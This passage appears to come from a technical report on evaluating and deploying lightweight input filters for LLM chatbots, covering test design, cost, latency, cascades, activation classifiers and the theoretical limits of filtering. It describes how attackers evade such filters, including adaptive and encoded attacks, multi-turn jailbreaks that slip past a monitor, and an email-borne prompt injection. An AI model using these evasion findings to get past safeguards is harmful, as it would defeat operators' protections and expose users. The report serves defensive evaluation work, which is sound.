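*CAPTURE* (2025) describes how to write look-alikes for a particular service. A language model puts trigger words into harmless requests about the service's subject, and the paper applies this method to six subjects. A service-specific test is even more important for a scope filter. XSTest, a well-known collection for measuring excessive refusals, includes a question about how to make one's wife "explode with laughter", which an export-control assistant should refuse as off-topic. IMDA warns that such correct refusals can look like mistakes when a narrow application is given a general test.

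The difficult cases for a scope filter are legitimate requests that don't resemble its examples, such as very short questions, questions with a long personal preamble and questions packed with technical terms. The export-control study tested none of these.

### An attacker who can try again

All the tests so far use a fixed list of attacks. Such a list overstates safety because its writers did not see the filter's decisions, and each attack gets only one try. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested ways to protect the Gemini models from instructions hidden in emails and documents. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, they report that small changes to the attacks defeated many defences that had done well on a fixed test set. Fomin reports that Nasr and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve recently published defences with adaptive attacks.

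An adaptive test starts by specifying what the attacker can see and do. Shi and colleagues distinguish an attacker who sees only the model's output from one who can also estimate its internal probabilities. In both cases the attacker tunes an attack on invented conversations. The researchers then measure its success on conversations not used for tuning, to see whether it works widely or just happened to work once.

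Testers of a chatbot's pre-filter would normally see only whether it admits or refuses a message. They should get as many tries as the service allows a real user, and know as much about the subject as that user would. The company gives them a list of goals, such as obtaining a working program from a shopping assistant, and records how many they achieve. A goal counts only if the main model gives the tester what they wanted. Otherwise, a tester could succeed by changing the request until it no longer asked for that.

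An attack's success rate can be much higher when counted per goal instead of per message. Microsoft's LLMail-Inject challenge invited people to attack a protected email assistant. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) reports that 0.8% of first-phase submissions fully succeeded. If each submission had that chance independently, someone who sent 100 would have a 56% chance of at least one success. Real attackers learn from their failures, so a persistent one could do better. Limiting repeated attempts may therefore protect a service more than slightly improving the filter's catch rate.

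A company whose product attracts resellers needs this test, but one worried only about customers who stray off-topic can skip it, since those customers rarely try twice. A good result shows only that these testers failed with this many tries, so the company should report the number of testers and the number of tries alongside it.

### A checklist

The company should write down a pass mark for each test before running it. IMDA allows changing a pass mark afterwards only with documented evidence, and says nobody should quietly change one to get a pass. It also recommends reading the failures, because a filter that scores 99% may still fail in a few dangerous cases.

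All the tests should be repeated at regular intervals, when users report a new problem, and after any significant change to the application, even one meant to affect only one kind of attack. For example, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of MTK's stored harmful examples with SAA-like ones. With Llama-3, MTK's catch rate on SAA attacks rose from 0.2% to 100%, but its average on the other eleven attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. With Mistral, the same change lowered the SAA rate from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average for the others from 47.2% to 9.5%.

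The first four rows below apply to every service. The threat model determines which of the others matter. The row on languages is easy to neglect. In one of IMDA's case studies, a manufacturer's chatbot had guardrails that could pass in English but failed in Chinese.

| Who sends the requests | What to test with | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Several hundred real requests, none used to build the filter or set its threshold | False refusal rate, with its interval |
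| Users of other languages | Legitimate requests in every language the service supports, written or checked by fluent speakers | False refusal rate for each language |
| Specialists | Legitimate requests dense with technical terms, part numbers and product names | False refusal rate, compared with plain requests |
| Users with alarming but innocent questions | Harmless on-topic requests that contain words typical of attacks | False refusal rate |
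| People who stray off-topic | Plain off-topic requests, including requests for code | Catch rate |
| People who copy known tricks | Published attacks, including some newer than the filter's training data | Catch rate for each trick |
| People who disguise off-topic requests | The same requests with no added keywords, with a few and with many, and in other languages | Catch rate for each version |
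| People who seek harm within the topic | Harmful on-topic questions written by a subject expert | Catch rate, beside the false refusal rate on similar innocent questions |
| Adaptive attackers | Testers with realistic feedback, knowledge and number of tries | Share of goals achieved, and the number of tries needed |

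## What do cost, speed and hardware allow?

A filter that passes all its tests can still be a poor choice if it costs more than it saves or makes every customer wait. Filters that use embeddings spend nearly all their time computing the embedding and very little comparing it with stored examples. A centroid filter needs about a thousand multiplications for the comparison. Searching the 13,811 attacks in Alanova and colleagues' codebook needs about 14 million, which takes an ordinary processor a few milliseconds. Rzepka and colleagues note that specialised software can search thousands of stored embeddings in under a millisecond. It is therefore worth comparing the speed of embedding models, but speed is no reason to prefer a centroid filter to a linear SVM or a codebook.

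### Milliseconds per request

Ahmed and colleagues timed their attack filter, Reflex-Guard, on a Tesla T4, a modest data-centre GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models). It handled one request at a time. The embedding took 35.27 ms and the fastest classifier, LightGBM, took another 2.32 ms. With all overheads included, these are the times in milliseconds for four of the classifiers over 100 prompts:

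| Classifier | Median | Mean | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 41 | 53 | 326 |
| LightGBM | 42 | 55 | 285 |
| HistGradientBoosting | 53 | 70 | 464 |
| XGBoost | 66 | 86 | 541 |

The medians are fast enough for a chatbot. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, measured a median wait of 288 ms for the first token from a large model serving 64 users. A 41 ms filter would lengthen that wait by about a seventh, but on the slowest requests, filtering would double or nearly triple it.

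The timings are rough. With 100 prompts, one or two slow requests determine the 99th percentile. Elsewhere in the paper, LightGBM averages 65 ms and HistGradientBoosting 53 ms, which reverses their order. The abstract also pairs HistGradientBoosting's catch rate with 37.6 ms, which is LightGBM's time without the overheads.

In the export-control study, the Gemma embedding model took about ten times as long as sentence-bert on a MacBook with an M1 Max chip and 64 GB of memory. The study gives no absolute times. The centroid filter resisted keyword stuffing reliably only with Gemma, so a company that wants this resistance has to accept the delay.

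Word-count filters such as PromptScreen skip the embedding and run on an ordinary processor (CPU). *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of filter with small language models fine-tuned to detect jailbreaks. Per request, the cheapest of those models cost 45 times as much as an SVM on word counts, and a two-billion-parameter Gemma cost 80 times as much. LightGBM on word counts came within one point of Gemma's F1 on familiar attacks for about a fifth of Gemma's cost. The SVM costs so little, however, that 45 times as much may still be small next to the cost of the main model.

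Larger guard models take longer. Ahmed and colleagues give 255 ms for Llama Guard 2, about six times the median for their own filter.

### Renting a judge

A company can also pay a supplier to judge each request. Since September 2026, several suppliers have sold "decision models", which return a choice or a score instead of writing text. The first was Jev, from TypeSafe AI. TypeSafe puts Jev's response time at 70 to 500 ms and its price at $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output (Witteveen, 2026, *Jev offers a cheaper way to make AI decisions*).

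Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class decision models* (2026) compares 21 systems on 534 general decisions. Jev cost $0.040 per 1,000 decisions, which implies about 950 tokens per decision at TypeSafe's price. A small open model cost an estimated $0.022 per 1,000. Three general-purpose language models used as judges cost between $0.24 and $0.59 and scored 90 to 97 for accuracy, against Jev's 90. The decisions weren't guardrail tasks, so the prices are more useful here than the scores.

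Comparisons of guardrails often involve a company with something to sell. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, October 2026) compares Jev with Red Hat's guardrails and was published on Red Hat's own website. Artificial Analysis produced *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes guard models and the chips that run them. Artificial Analysis says it worked independently and that the field has no common standard for such tests. A commercial interest can influence which tasks, settings and rivals a benchmark includes, though it doesn't make the benchmark wrong. A buyer should repeat the comparison on its own requests.

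The buyer also has to set the threshold. Saha (2026) warns in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* that people often leave it at the default of 0.50 without checking whether that suits their task.

### When a scope filter pays for itself

A scope filter saves money each time it stops an off-topic request that the main model would have answered. It costs money each time it runs, and again each time it turns away a customer. It pays if

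$$s\,c\,m \;>\; f+(1-s)\,r\,L$$

where $s$ is the share of requests that are off-topic, $c$ is the catch rate, $m$ is the cost of answering one off-topic request, $f$ is the cost of running the filter once, $r$ is the false refusal rate and $L$ is the cost of losing one legitimate request.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of requests are off-topic and each costs $0.01 to answer. The filter catches 90% of them and costs $0.0001 per request to run. It also refuses 1% of legitimate requests, and each of these refusals costs the company $0.05 in lost customers. Over a million requests, the filter saves $450, but it costs $100 to run and $475 in lost customers, so the company loses $125.

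If each off-topic answer costs $0.10 instead, the filter saves $4,500, and the company's net gain is $3,925. Long programming tasks could plausibly cost that much, especially if someone has connected the chatbot to a coding tool. With the other figures unchanged, the filter breaks even when an off-topic answer costs about $0.013.

In the $0.01 case, the company would lose money even if the filter were free, because the lost customers cost more than the filter saves. A perfect catch rate would raise the savings to only $500, which isn't enough to break even. Halving the false refusal rate would turn the $125 loss into a gain of about $112. A company in this position should therefore work on reducing false refusals before looking for a cheaper or stricter filter. The logistic regression in Reflex-Guard refused 5.4% of harmless prompts. At that rate, a scope filter in this example would lose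 the company about $2,565 in customers per million requests.

The formula overstates the savings if the main model already refuses most off-topic requests, as the strongest models did in Lei and colleagues' tests. Then $m$ is only the cost of reading the request and the system prompt and writing a short refusal. If $m$ is $0.002, the filter in the example saves $90 per million requests, which is less than it costs to run.

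For an attack filter, $m$ has to include the damage a successful attack could do. Counting that damage can justify a much more expensive filter, but the damage is much harder to estimate than the price of an answer.

### How a cascade divides the work

The most expensive model in Benchmark Heaven's comparison costs $0.59 per 1,000 decisions. Using it to judge every request would cost more than the filter saves in the $0.01 example. A cascade reduces that cost by sending the judge only the doubtful requests, which are those whose scores from the cheap filter fall between two thresholds. The filter admits requests below the lower threshold and refuses those above the upper one. A scope filter whose high scores mean "on-topic" does the reverse.

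Here is an invented example with 10,000 requests:

| | Admitted at once | Sent to the judge | Refused at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 off-topic requests | 50 | 150 | 300 |
| 9,500 legitimate requests | 8,650 | 840 | 10 |

Suppose the judge catches 80% of the off-topic requests it checks and wrongly refuses 2% of the legitimate ones. It stops another 120 off-topic requests, so the cascade catches 420 of 500, or 84%. It also refuses about 17 more legitimate requests, bringing the total to 27, or 0.3%. The cascade does better on both counts than the judge alone, which would catch 80% and refuse 2% at the same error rates. The judge also checks only 990 requests, which at the prices above lowers the cost of checking a million requests from about $590 to about $160, including $100 for the cheap filter.

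Real cascades may gain less, because the doubtful requests are usually the hard ones and the judge may do worse on them than on average. The lightweight filter also admitted 50 off-topic requests without passing them to the judge, so even a perfect judge could not raise the catch rate above 90%.

This happened on a larger scale in GuardChain, a cascade by Majhi and colleagues. It checks a prompt against a list of patterns, then with a word-count classifier on a CPU, and finally with a 130-million-parameter neural network on a GPU. On familiar kinds of prompt, the CPU classifier settled 80% of cases, and the cascade cost as little as a fifth of what it would cost to run the GPU network on every prompt. But when attacks came from five collections left out of training, the CPU classifier scored most of those attacks as clearly harmless.

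Majhi and colleagues say that 72% of these unfamiliar attacks never reached the GPU, but that figure is probably too high. Nearly all the prompts in this test were attacks, so the cascade's F1 of 0.573 implies that it caught about 40% of them. If 72% had passed without a second check, it could have caught at most 28%. Without the GPU network, the F1 was 0.435, which implies a catch rate of about 28%, so the 72% seems to be the share that the earlier checks missed on their own. The GPU network received only 20% of the prompts, so at least half of the attacks got in without a second check.

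Moving the thresholds helps only if the missed attacks score close to them. A more reliable precaution is to send the judge a random 1% of the requests that the cheap filter admits. In the invented example, this would add about $5 per million requests. This would stop few attacks, but the company would learn which kinds its filter misses.

### Activation classifiers in production

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described cascades that start with a classifier on the main model's activations. These classifiers are only borderline pre-filters, but they show how little computation a check can require when a company controls the model.

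Anthropic's earlier system used separate language models to check the user's request and the main model's answer. In the tests described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it added 23.7% to the cost of running the main model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare three newer versions with it:

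| System | Compute, with the earlier system as 100% | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 100% | 0.073% |
| One model reading request and answer together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Activation classifier, then a language model | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is relative to the earlier classifiers, not to Claude. If those still added about 23.7% to the cost of running the main model, the newest system would add a little under 1%.

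The abstract's refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the classifiers ran in "shadow" mode, scoring requests without acting on the results. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own figure for the earlier system is 0.073%, so the improvement may be much smaller than that comparison suggests. Both of the other new systems had lower refusal rates than the newest one. All these rates include justified refusals, so the false refusal rates are probably lower.

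Most of the savings came from making the first check use almost no compute. In the cascade of two language models, the smaller model needed about a third as much compute as the larger one but processed all traffic, while the larger one processed about 10%. The cascade therefore used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the larger model on everything, and the smaller model accounted for 77% of that. The activation classifier uses almost no compute and sends 5.5% of traffic onward, for a total of about 0.055, an eighth of the two-model cascade's total. For the traffic sent onward, the final score is a weighted average of both classifiers' scores, so the activation classifier still influences the decision.

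*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's classifiers for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, and reports that its findings informed the classifiers now running in Gemini. The chosen activation classifier cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model judge. A two-threshold cascade that sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than either the classifier or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. The weighting counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The paper also reports that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. That must refer to a different setting or to unusually short requests, because sending 8% of average-length requests to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all.

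On test data, the activation classifier alone flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests and 6.7% of harmless security questions. It missed 8.6% of short, plain attacks and 42% of those rewritten as stories. Flash did better on the stories, missing 21%, but it flagged 14% of the harmless security questions. These rates can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 0.05%, which comes from live traffic and a system that screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

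Long prompts caused a separate problem. A simple classifier that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks buried in long stretches of code, because the harmless text outweighed the attack. The chosen classifier scored each prompt by its worst short passage instead and missed 3%. An embedding that averages a long message could hide an attack in the same way.

An activation classifier needs little arithmetic, but it can still slow a server noticeably. Cunningham and colleagues, who describe the overhead as "effectively zero", calculate that a classifier reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate four-billion-parameter language model. Alfano and colleagues, at the AI company Reflection AI, measured the slowdown on real servers. They ran their classifier alongside a large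 model called Beam on four NVIDIA B300 GPUs, with 64 users at once, and held back each token until the classifier had scored it. The servers produced 4.8% less text, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 ms.

Giving the classifier its own fifth GPU cut the loss of output to 0.6%, the figure in the paper's abstract. But five GPUs then produce slightly less text than four do without a classifier, so output per GPU falls by about 20%. Unless a fifth GPU is already idle, running the classifier on the same GPUs as the language model is more efficient.

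At its looser setting, the same classifier caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in long test conversations and flagged 5.4% of the harmless conversations. It flagged 18 of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions (0.56%).

### Four settings

An organisation that handles private data on its own premises may not be able to send requests to a rented judge. For the export-control assistant, for example, Rzepka and colleagues note that privacy and security concerns usually prevent even training on real enquiries. A local embedding filter avoids this problem. If the organisation also runs its own main model, it could use an activation classifier too, but it would need far more than 86 questions to train it. Alfano and colleagues used over a million labelled passages.

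Idle hardware can cost more than the filter's computation. Suppose a GPU costs $0.50 an hour, another illustrative figure. At 37.6 ms per request, it could check about 95,000 requests an hour for about $0.000005 each. If the assistant receives only 20 questions an hour, each check costs $0.025, more than the $0.01 answer it might save. A service with little traffic should run its filter on a CPU or on the machine that already runs the main model.

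Memory is often the main limit on an edge device, such as a phone or a factory terminal. At two bytes per parameter, Reflex-Guard's embedding model needs about 66 MB, Japanese BERT about 220 MB and BGE-M3 about 1.1 GB. The Gemma embedding model has about nine billion parameters and needs about 18 GB, too much for nearly any phone. Storing each parameter in four bits would reduce that to about 4.5 GB. Rzepka and colleagues plan to measure how much such compression lowers the refusal rate. Compression can also shift the scores, so the company would have to reset the threshold. A filter on the user's own device makes sense only if the main model runs there too.

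A company that rents its main model usually can't see the activations, so it has to choose between a local filter and a rented judge. A rented judge needs no hardware but adds network delay. The company can hide that delay by starting the judge and the main model together and cancelling the answer if the judge refuses the request. But the company then pays for some of the main model's work on every refused request, which defeats much of the purpose of a scope filter but may be acceptable for an attack filter.

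A high-volume public service keeps its hardware busy, so each check costs little and mistakes matter more. With a million legitimate requests a day, a false refusal rate of 1% rejects 10,000 of them and a rate of 0.05% rejects 500. Each day, 10,000 requests also take longer than the 99th percentile response time, so slow cases deserve as much attention as the median. The operator must also decide whether to admit or refuse requests when the filter fails or can't keep up. If the filter only prevents freeloading, admitting everyone for ten minutes costs a little money, while refusing everyone shuts the service down. If it guards against serious harm, a short shutdown may be better.

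## What can a lightweight filter not stop?

A pre-filter is cheap because it does much less work than the model behind it, so the main model may understand requests that the filter can't. Encoded text is an everyday example. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, disguised 100 harmful prompts in three ways and gave every version to LlamaGuard-8B, a guard model far larger than most pre-filters. It caught 72 of the plain prompts, 50 of those wrapped in a template, 20 of those placed inside program code and 12 of those in Base64. (The paper's abstract compares the 12% with a published accuracy of 95%, but 72% is the fairer baseline.)

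Refusing encoded text closes much of this gap for a customer-service bot, but it doesn't help if a hostile request looks exactly like an innocent one.

### The filtering theorem

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that such requests can exist. It considers a powerful, untrusted model and a filter whose builder can query the model but can't look inside it. The filter must accept nearly all innocent prompts, which rules out refusing everything. It must also run much faster than the model, because anyone able to build an equally powerful filter could train a trustworthy model instead.

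The theorem is roughly that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of hostile prompts that can make the model produce harmful output, and no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the hostile prompts from the innocent ones. Producing a hostile prompt takes about as much computing time as producing an innocent one.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a message that takes little work to prepare but a set amount of time to open, however many processors the reader has. Cryptographers have proposed such puzzles since 1996, but their security depends on unproved assumptions. If these assumptions hold, a model with enough time can read a message that a filter with much less time can't.

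Ball and colleagues also prove two variants under weaker cryptographic assumptions. These apply to any filter that runs in polynomial time (roughly, any practical filter), even one slower than the model. But both hold only if the model helps the attacker, for example through a shared secret key, which a shop that rents a reputable model has little reason to expect.

The main theorem shows that some model defeats every fast filter, though Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in contrived ways. They still conclude that filtering harmful inputs without access to a model's internals is "in principle, impossible". That is true of a method guaranteed to work for every model, but a company can't use the theorem to judge how well a particular filter will protect a particular chatbot. The theorem also doesn't show that filters fail against ordinary attackers, such as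 someone who copies a role-play prompt from the internet and isn't using cryptography.

Their best reply is that theoretical weaknesses sometimes become real ones. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts, which exploited a flaw that had once seemed contrived. The warning is reasonable, but one case, chosen because the flaw was exploited, can't show how often that happens.

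The theorem also requires a varied supply of innocent prompts, so it doesn't cover an assistant that accepts only a short list of fixed questions. Transurban, a toll-road company that worked with Yang and colleagues, used to run a menu-based assistant like this, which could give only replies that its developers had written. The company replaced it with one built on a language model, which can understand customers' own words but no longer has that protection.

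Checking answers instead of requests only partly avoids the problem. Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for output checks, even ones that run for longer than the model. But their result concerns answers whose harm is itself hard to recognise, such as a business plan that would quietly exclude certain clients. An off-topic answer, such as a sorting program in a shop's chat window, is much easier to spot.

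### Harmful wholes from permitted parts

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) give a simpler argument in *LLM Censorship* that doesn't rely on cryptography. A user can ask for harmless components in separate conversations and then combine them into something harmful, such as a malicious program whose parts may all have ordinary uses. A filter that reads one request at a time has no good reason to refuse any of them. A larger filter would have the same problem because the evidence of harm isn't in the request.

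The filter could refuse one essential part, but it would then refuse everyone who asked for it. If honest programmers who ask for that part outnumber attackers 1,000 to one, the filter refuses 1,000 of them to stop one attack.

In the most extreme case that Glukhov and colleagues describe, the system allows only two different replies. If the model followed instructions reliably, a user could still extract a forbidden text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a 1,000-character answer would take 8,000 requests, or 80 days with a limit of 100 requests a day. Ordinary controls such as this limit can therefore make a theoretically possible attack very unattractive.

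The attacker also has to know what to ask for and how the parts fit together. A model that supplies letters of the alphabet doesn't help someone who doesn't already know the text they want to spell. Glukhov and colleagues note that the model might supply the plan too, but asking for it gives the filter another chance to detect the attack.

Splitting a request should be less useful against a scope filter. If someone who wants free coding help splits a programming task into five parts, a shop's assistant receives five requests for code, all of them off-topic. But a harmful request can sometimes be split into harmless parts, so an export-control assistant is still exposed to a series of innocent-looking questions about its own subject.

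*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies attempts to copy a model by querying it, suggests that judging related queries together may reveal an attack that no single query does. But it says existing defences of this kind probably detect attacks only after they happen. Attackers reportedly use many accounts in different places, which makes it hard to tell which queries belong together.

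### A conversation monitor that stayed silent

Within one conversation, the filter at least knows which messages are related. In their audit of jailbreak defences, Pratap and colleagues tested a monitor on four-message conversations that divided a harmful goal into polite steps. After message $i$, the monitor computes a score $\ell_i$, which is positive if the evidence points to harm and negative if it points to an ordinary conversation. It keeps a running total:

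$$G_i=\max(0,\;G_{i-1}+\ell_i),\qquad G_0=0$$

The monitor raises an alarm when $G_i$ reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 3, scores of 1, 1.5 and 1 trigger an alarm at the third message. Scores of 0.4, −0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 total only 1.0, so the monitor raises no alarm even if the fourth answer completes something harmful.

Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak, and the monitor missed 2,220 of those (87.9%). The main models also did worse than on single messages. DeepSeek-R1 had refused all 100 single-message jailbreaks but was jailbroken in 75.7% of the longer conversations.

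Pratap and colleagues count the monitor's 523 alarms in the other 3,474 conversations as false, which gives a false alarm rate of 15.1%. But all 6,000 conversations appear to have been attacks. If so, these alarms were for attacks that failed, some perhaps because the monitor stopped them. The rate doesn't show how often the monitor would interrupt an honest customer. Even if all 523 alarms prevented a jailbreak, the monitor would have missed 2,220 of 3,049 jailbreaks, or 73%, which is still a poor result.

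The audit's result may also not be typical of conversation monitors. The monitor's developers had reported a 93% success rate on their own benchmark. They hadn't specified how to accumulate evidence, so the auditors chose to use a running total. Half of the audit's records used a keyword scorer, which is likely to miss polite wording, and the published totals don't separate these from the records scored by a language model. Qiu and Li's prototype filter did much better on other conversations when it read everything the user had written so far, though it also flagged many harmless conversations.

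### Text that arrives after the check

A filter on the user's message can't catch indirect prompt injection, because the hostile text arrives later. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks Gemini to summarize unread emails, and one email contains an attacker's instruction to forward the user's private messages.

Filtering incoming emails helps, but the meaning of the text may not be enough to identify an attack. "Forward this to the accounts department" is a sensible instruction from the user and an ordinary sentence in a colleague's email, but it is an attack when a stranger writes it hoping the assistant will obey. The sentence has the same embedding in all three cases, so a filter that scores only that sentence must produce the same result each time. The filter also needs information about who wrote the text and what the user asked for.

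*MINE* (2026) describes a filter that uses the user's question in this way. It reads retrieved text before the main model does and keeps the passages most relevant to the question. It therefore works as a scope filter for documents, and the scope changes with each question. In the paper's example, the injected instruction is to write a shoe advertisement, and the text around it is unrelated. An injected instruction on the same subject as the question would presumably be harder to remove.

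Shi and colleagues attacked an undefended Gemini 2.0 with three automated methods. In every scenario, at least one method produced a text that worked in more than 70% of test cases, and a highly successful text could cost less than $10 to develop. When the researchers ran the retrieved text through a perplexity filter set to flag 1% of harmless text, the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

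Google then trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore instructions in retrieved text. In one test, attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% on Gemini 2.5. This drop overstated the improvement, because a new attack developed against Gemini 2.5 succeeded 94.6% of the time in a scenario involving calendar events.

Adding a warning after the retrieved text reduced that rate to 6.2%. The warning is probably the main reason the rate is so low, since it had already reduced the equivalent rate for Gemini 2.0 to 10.8%. But because it tells the model not to reveal private information, it could block sharing that the user wants. The experiments left out the other safeguards in Google's products, so these rates don't measure how often attacks succeed against Gemini as customers use it.

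### What an attacker learns from a refusal

An attacker who sees a refusal learns which side of the filter's threshold the request fell on. By comparing a refused request with a similar one that passed, the attacker can work out what triggers the filter and use that in the next attempt. Shi and colleagues tested 24 combinations of attack and defence, and in 16 of them an attack developed against the defence did at least as well as one developed without it.

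A company can withhold scores and the rule a request broke, but it can't hide whether the model answered. It can also limit the number of attempts. The most successful attack on Gemini 2.5 took 2,160 queries to develop. At 100 queries a day, that would take one account 22 days, or 22 accounts a single day.

Query limits are less useful if the attacker can practise on a copy of the filter. If a codebook filter uses a public embedding model and a public set of attacks, anyone can build a close copy, and the company can't limit how often an attacker queries that copy.

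### Ageing and repair

A fixed filter misses more attacks over time, even if no attacker studies it, because new attacks stop resembling the ones its builders knew. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured this in *JailbreaksOverTime*, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month's data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

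Retraining the detector every week reduced misses from 4% to 0.3% at a false refusal rate of 0.1%. After the first month, this needed no human labels because each new version trained on the previous version's classifications of that week's requests. This works if attacks change gradually, but if a completely new attack gets through, it enters the training data labeled as harmless.

These results probably overstate how well both versions of the detector work. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers didn't know about it. They also sampled many of the jailbreaks by popularity on a website, so well-known ones could recur from week to week. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the detector performs against people who copy known jailbreaks than against attackers who adapt to it.

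Defenders reply that they can repair a filter quickly once they've seen a new attack. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) made the early case for this in *Rapid Response*. They had a language model write roughly 1,000 variations on each of six kinds of jailbreak, starting from one successful example of each kind. Fine-tuning a guard model on these variations cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240, and that of unseen variants by a factor of more than 15.

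However, the guard model had eight billion parameters. Peng and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on embeddings, which is much closer to a lightweight pre-filter, but its protection weakened more than the guard model's when the attacks changed. Their method also depends on someone discovering jailbreaks after they have succeeded.

Later work has made it more practical to repair a filter. Yang and colleagues built a 137-million-parameter classifier that looks for unfamiliar requests and learns from them. It reached its best catch rate on new attacks after a median of two updates, compared with four for LlamaGuard. Its F1 on familiar prompts was 85% after the final updates, so a company would still need to check how often it refused legitimate customers.

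*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair system that the security company Sangfor has used since April 2026. It adapts a 1.7-billion-parameter guard model to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work instead of 40 to 90. In its first two months, it handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. Staff must first confirm the threat and supply at least 30 examples, so the 16 to 24 hours probably don't include the time an attack goes unnoticed.

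To find new kinds of harmful request, the system computes a novelty score from embeddings:

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{x'}\bigl(1-\cos(x,x')\bigr)$$

The sum covers the ten training examples nearest to the request $x$. If their average similarity to it is 0.85, the score is 0.15. This resembles a codebook filter in reverse, because it picks out requests that are far from everything in the store. The system groups the most unusual requests and sends a group to staff only if it has at least 30 members. A lightweight embedding model can therefore help find a gap in the filter even if it can't close it.

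Storing a new attack in a codebook is even quicker, but Ming and colleagues write that these methods "generalize weakly" to variants. The strongest evidence for rapid repair comes from guard models, but even Sangfor's guard model is about 50 times the size of the embedding model in Reflex-Guard.

### Is it enough to make attacks expensive?

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) argues that imperfect protections are useful because they make attacks harder and more expensive. They may also force attackers to use methods that are easier to notice.

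This argument works well for freeloading. Suppose a reseller spends $200 finding a way past the filter and earns $0.05 per stolen answer. The reseller must then steal 4,000 answers to break even. If the company repairs the filter within a day and limits each account to 100 requests a day, the reseller needs 40 accounts. A filter that cost twice as much to get past would raise this to 80. The company doesn't need a guarantee, since an occasional free answer costs it very little.

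The argument is weaker if one answer can do serious harm. Someone who wants a single piece of dangerous information needs to succeed only once, so a fix the next day comes too late. Making attacks harder will still deter some people, but the company can't treat the remaining successes as minor.

### Controls for the gaps

Each control in this table addresses something that a filter on the user's message can't do.

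| Limit of the filter | Control | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It can't read everything the main model can | A check on the model's output | The answer may be in code too, and the company has already paid for it |
| It can't connect separate requests | Sign-in, with monitoring of each account | One person may use many accounts |
| It can't stop people from trying again | Rate limits, with a pause after repeated refusals | Attackers may practise on a copy |
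| It will admit some off-topic requests | A spending limit for each account | Many accounts may each stay under the limit |
| It can't see text that arrives later | Restricted tool permissions and user confirmation | Hostile text may still distort the answer |

A spending limit works however clever the attacker is. If each account can use at most $0.20 of computing a day, 1,000 accounts can cost the company at most $200 a day. The sign-in requirements determine how hard it is to get those 1,000 accounts. The groups that cycled through ChatPRD's free trials suggest that requiring only an email address is probably too weak to stop resellers.

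Tool permissions do the same for indirect prompt injection. An assistant that only summarises emails needs permission to read them but not to send them. Without a sending tool, it can't forward private messages, however persuasive the hidden instruction is. If an assistant needs a risky tool, it can ask the user before using it, as Gemini may do before deleting a calendar event.

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes central rules for which tools the assistant may use and in what combinations. Google can change these rules through a configuration update, which is faster than retraining a model. Zhang and colleagues recommend monitoring for oversized requests, sudden bursts of tool calls and repeated attempts to get around a refusal.

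An output check can also help keep the filter up to date. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), when the input check misses a jailbreak that the output check catches, the system saves the prompt as a candidate for the input check's store of attacks. A person should review these candidates for mistakes before adding them to a codebook.
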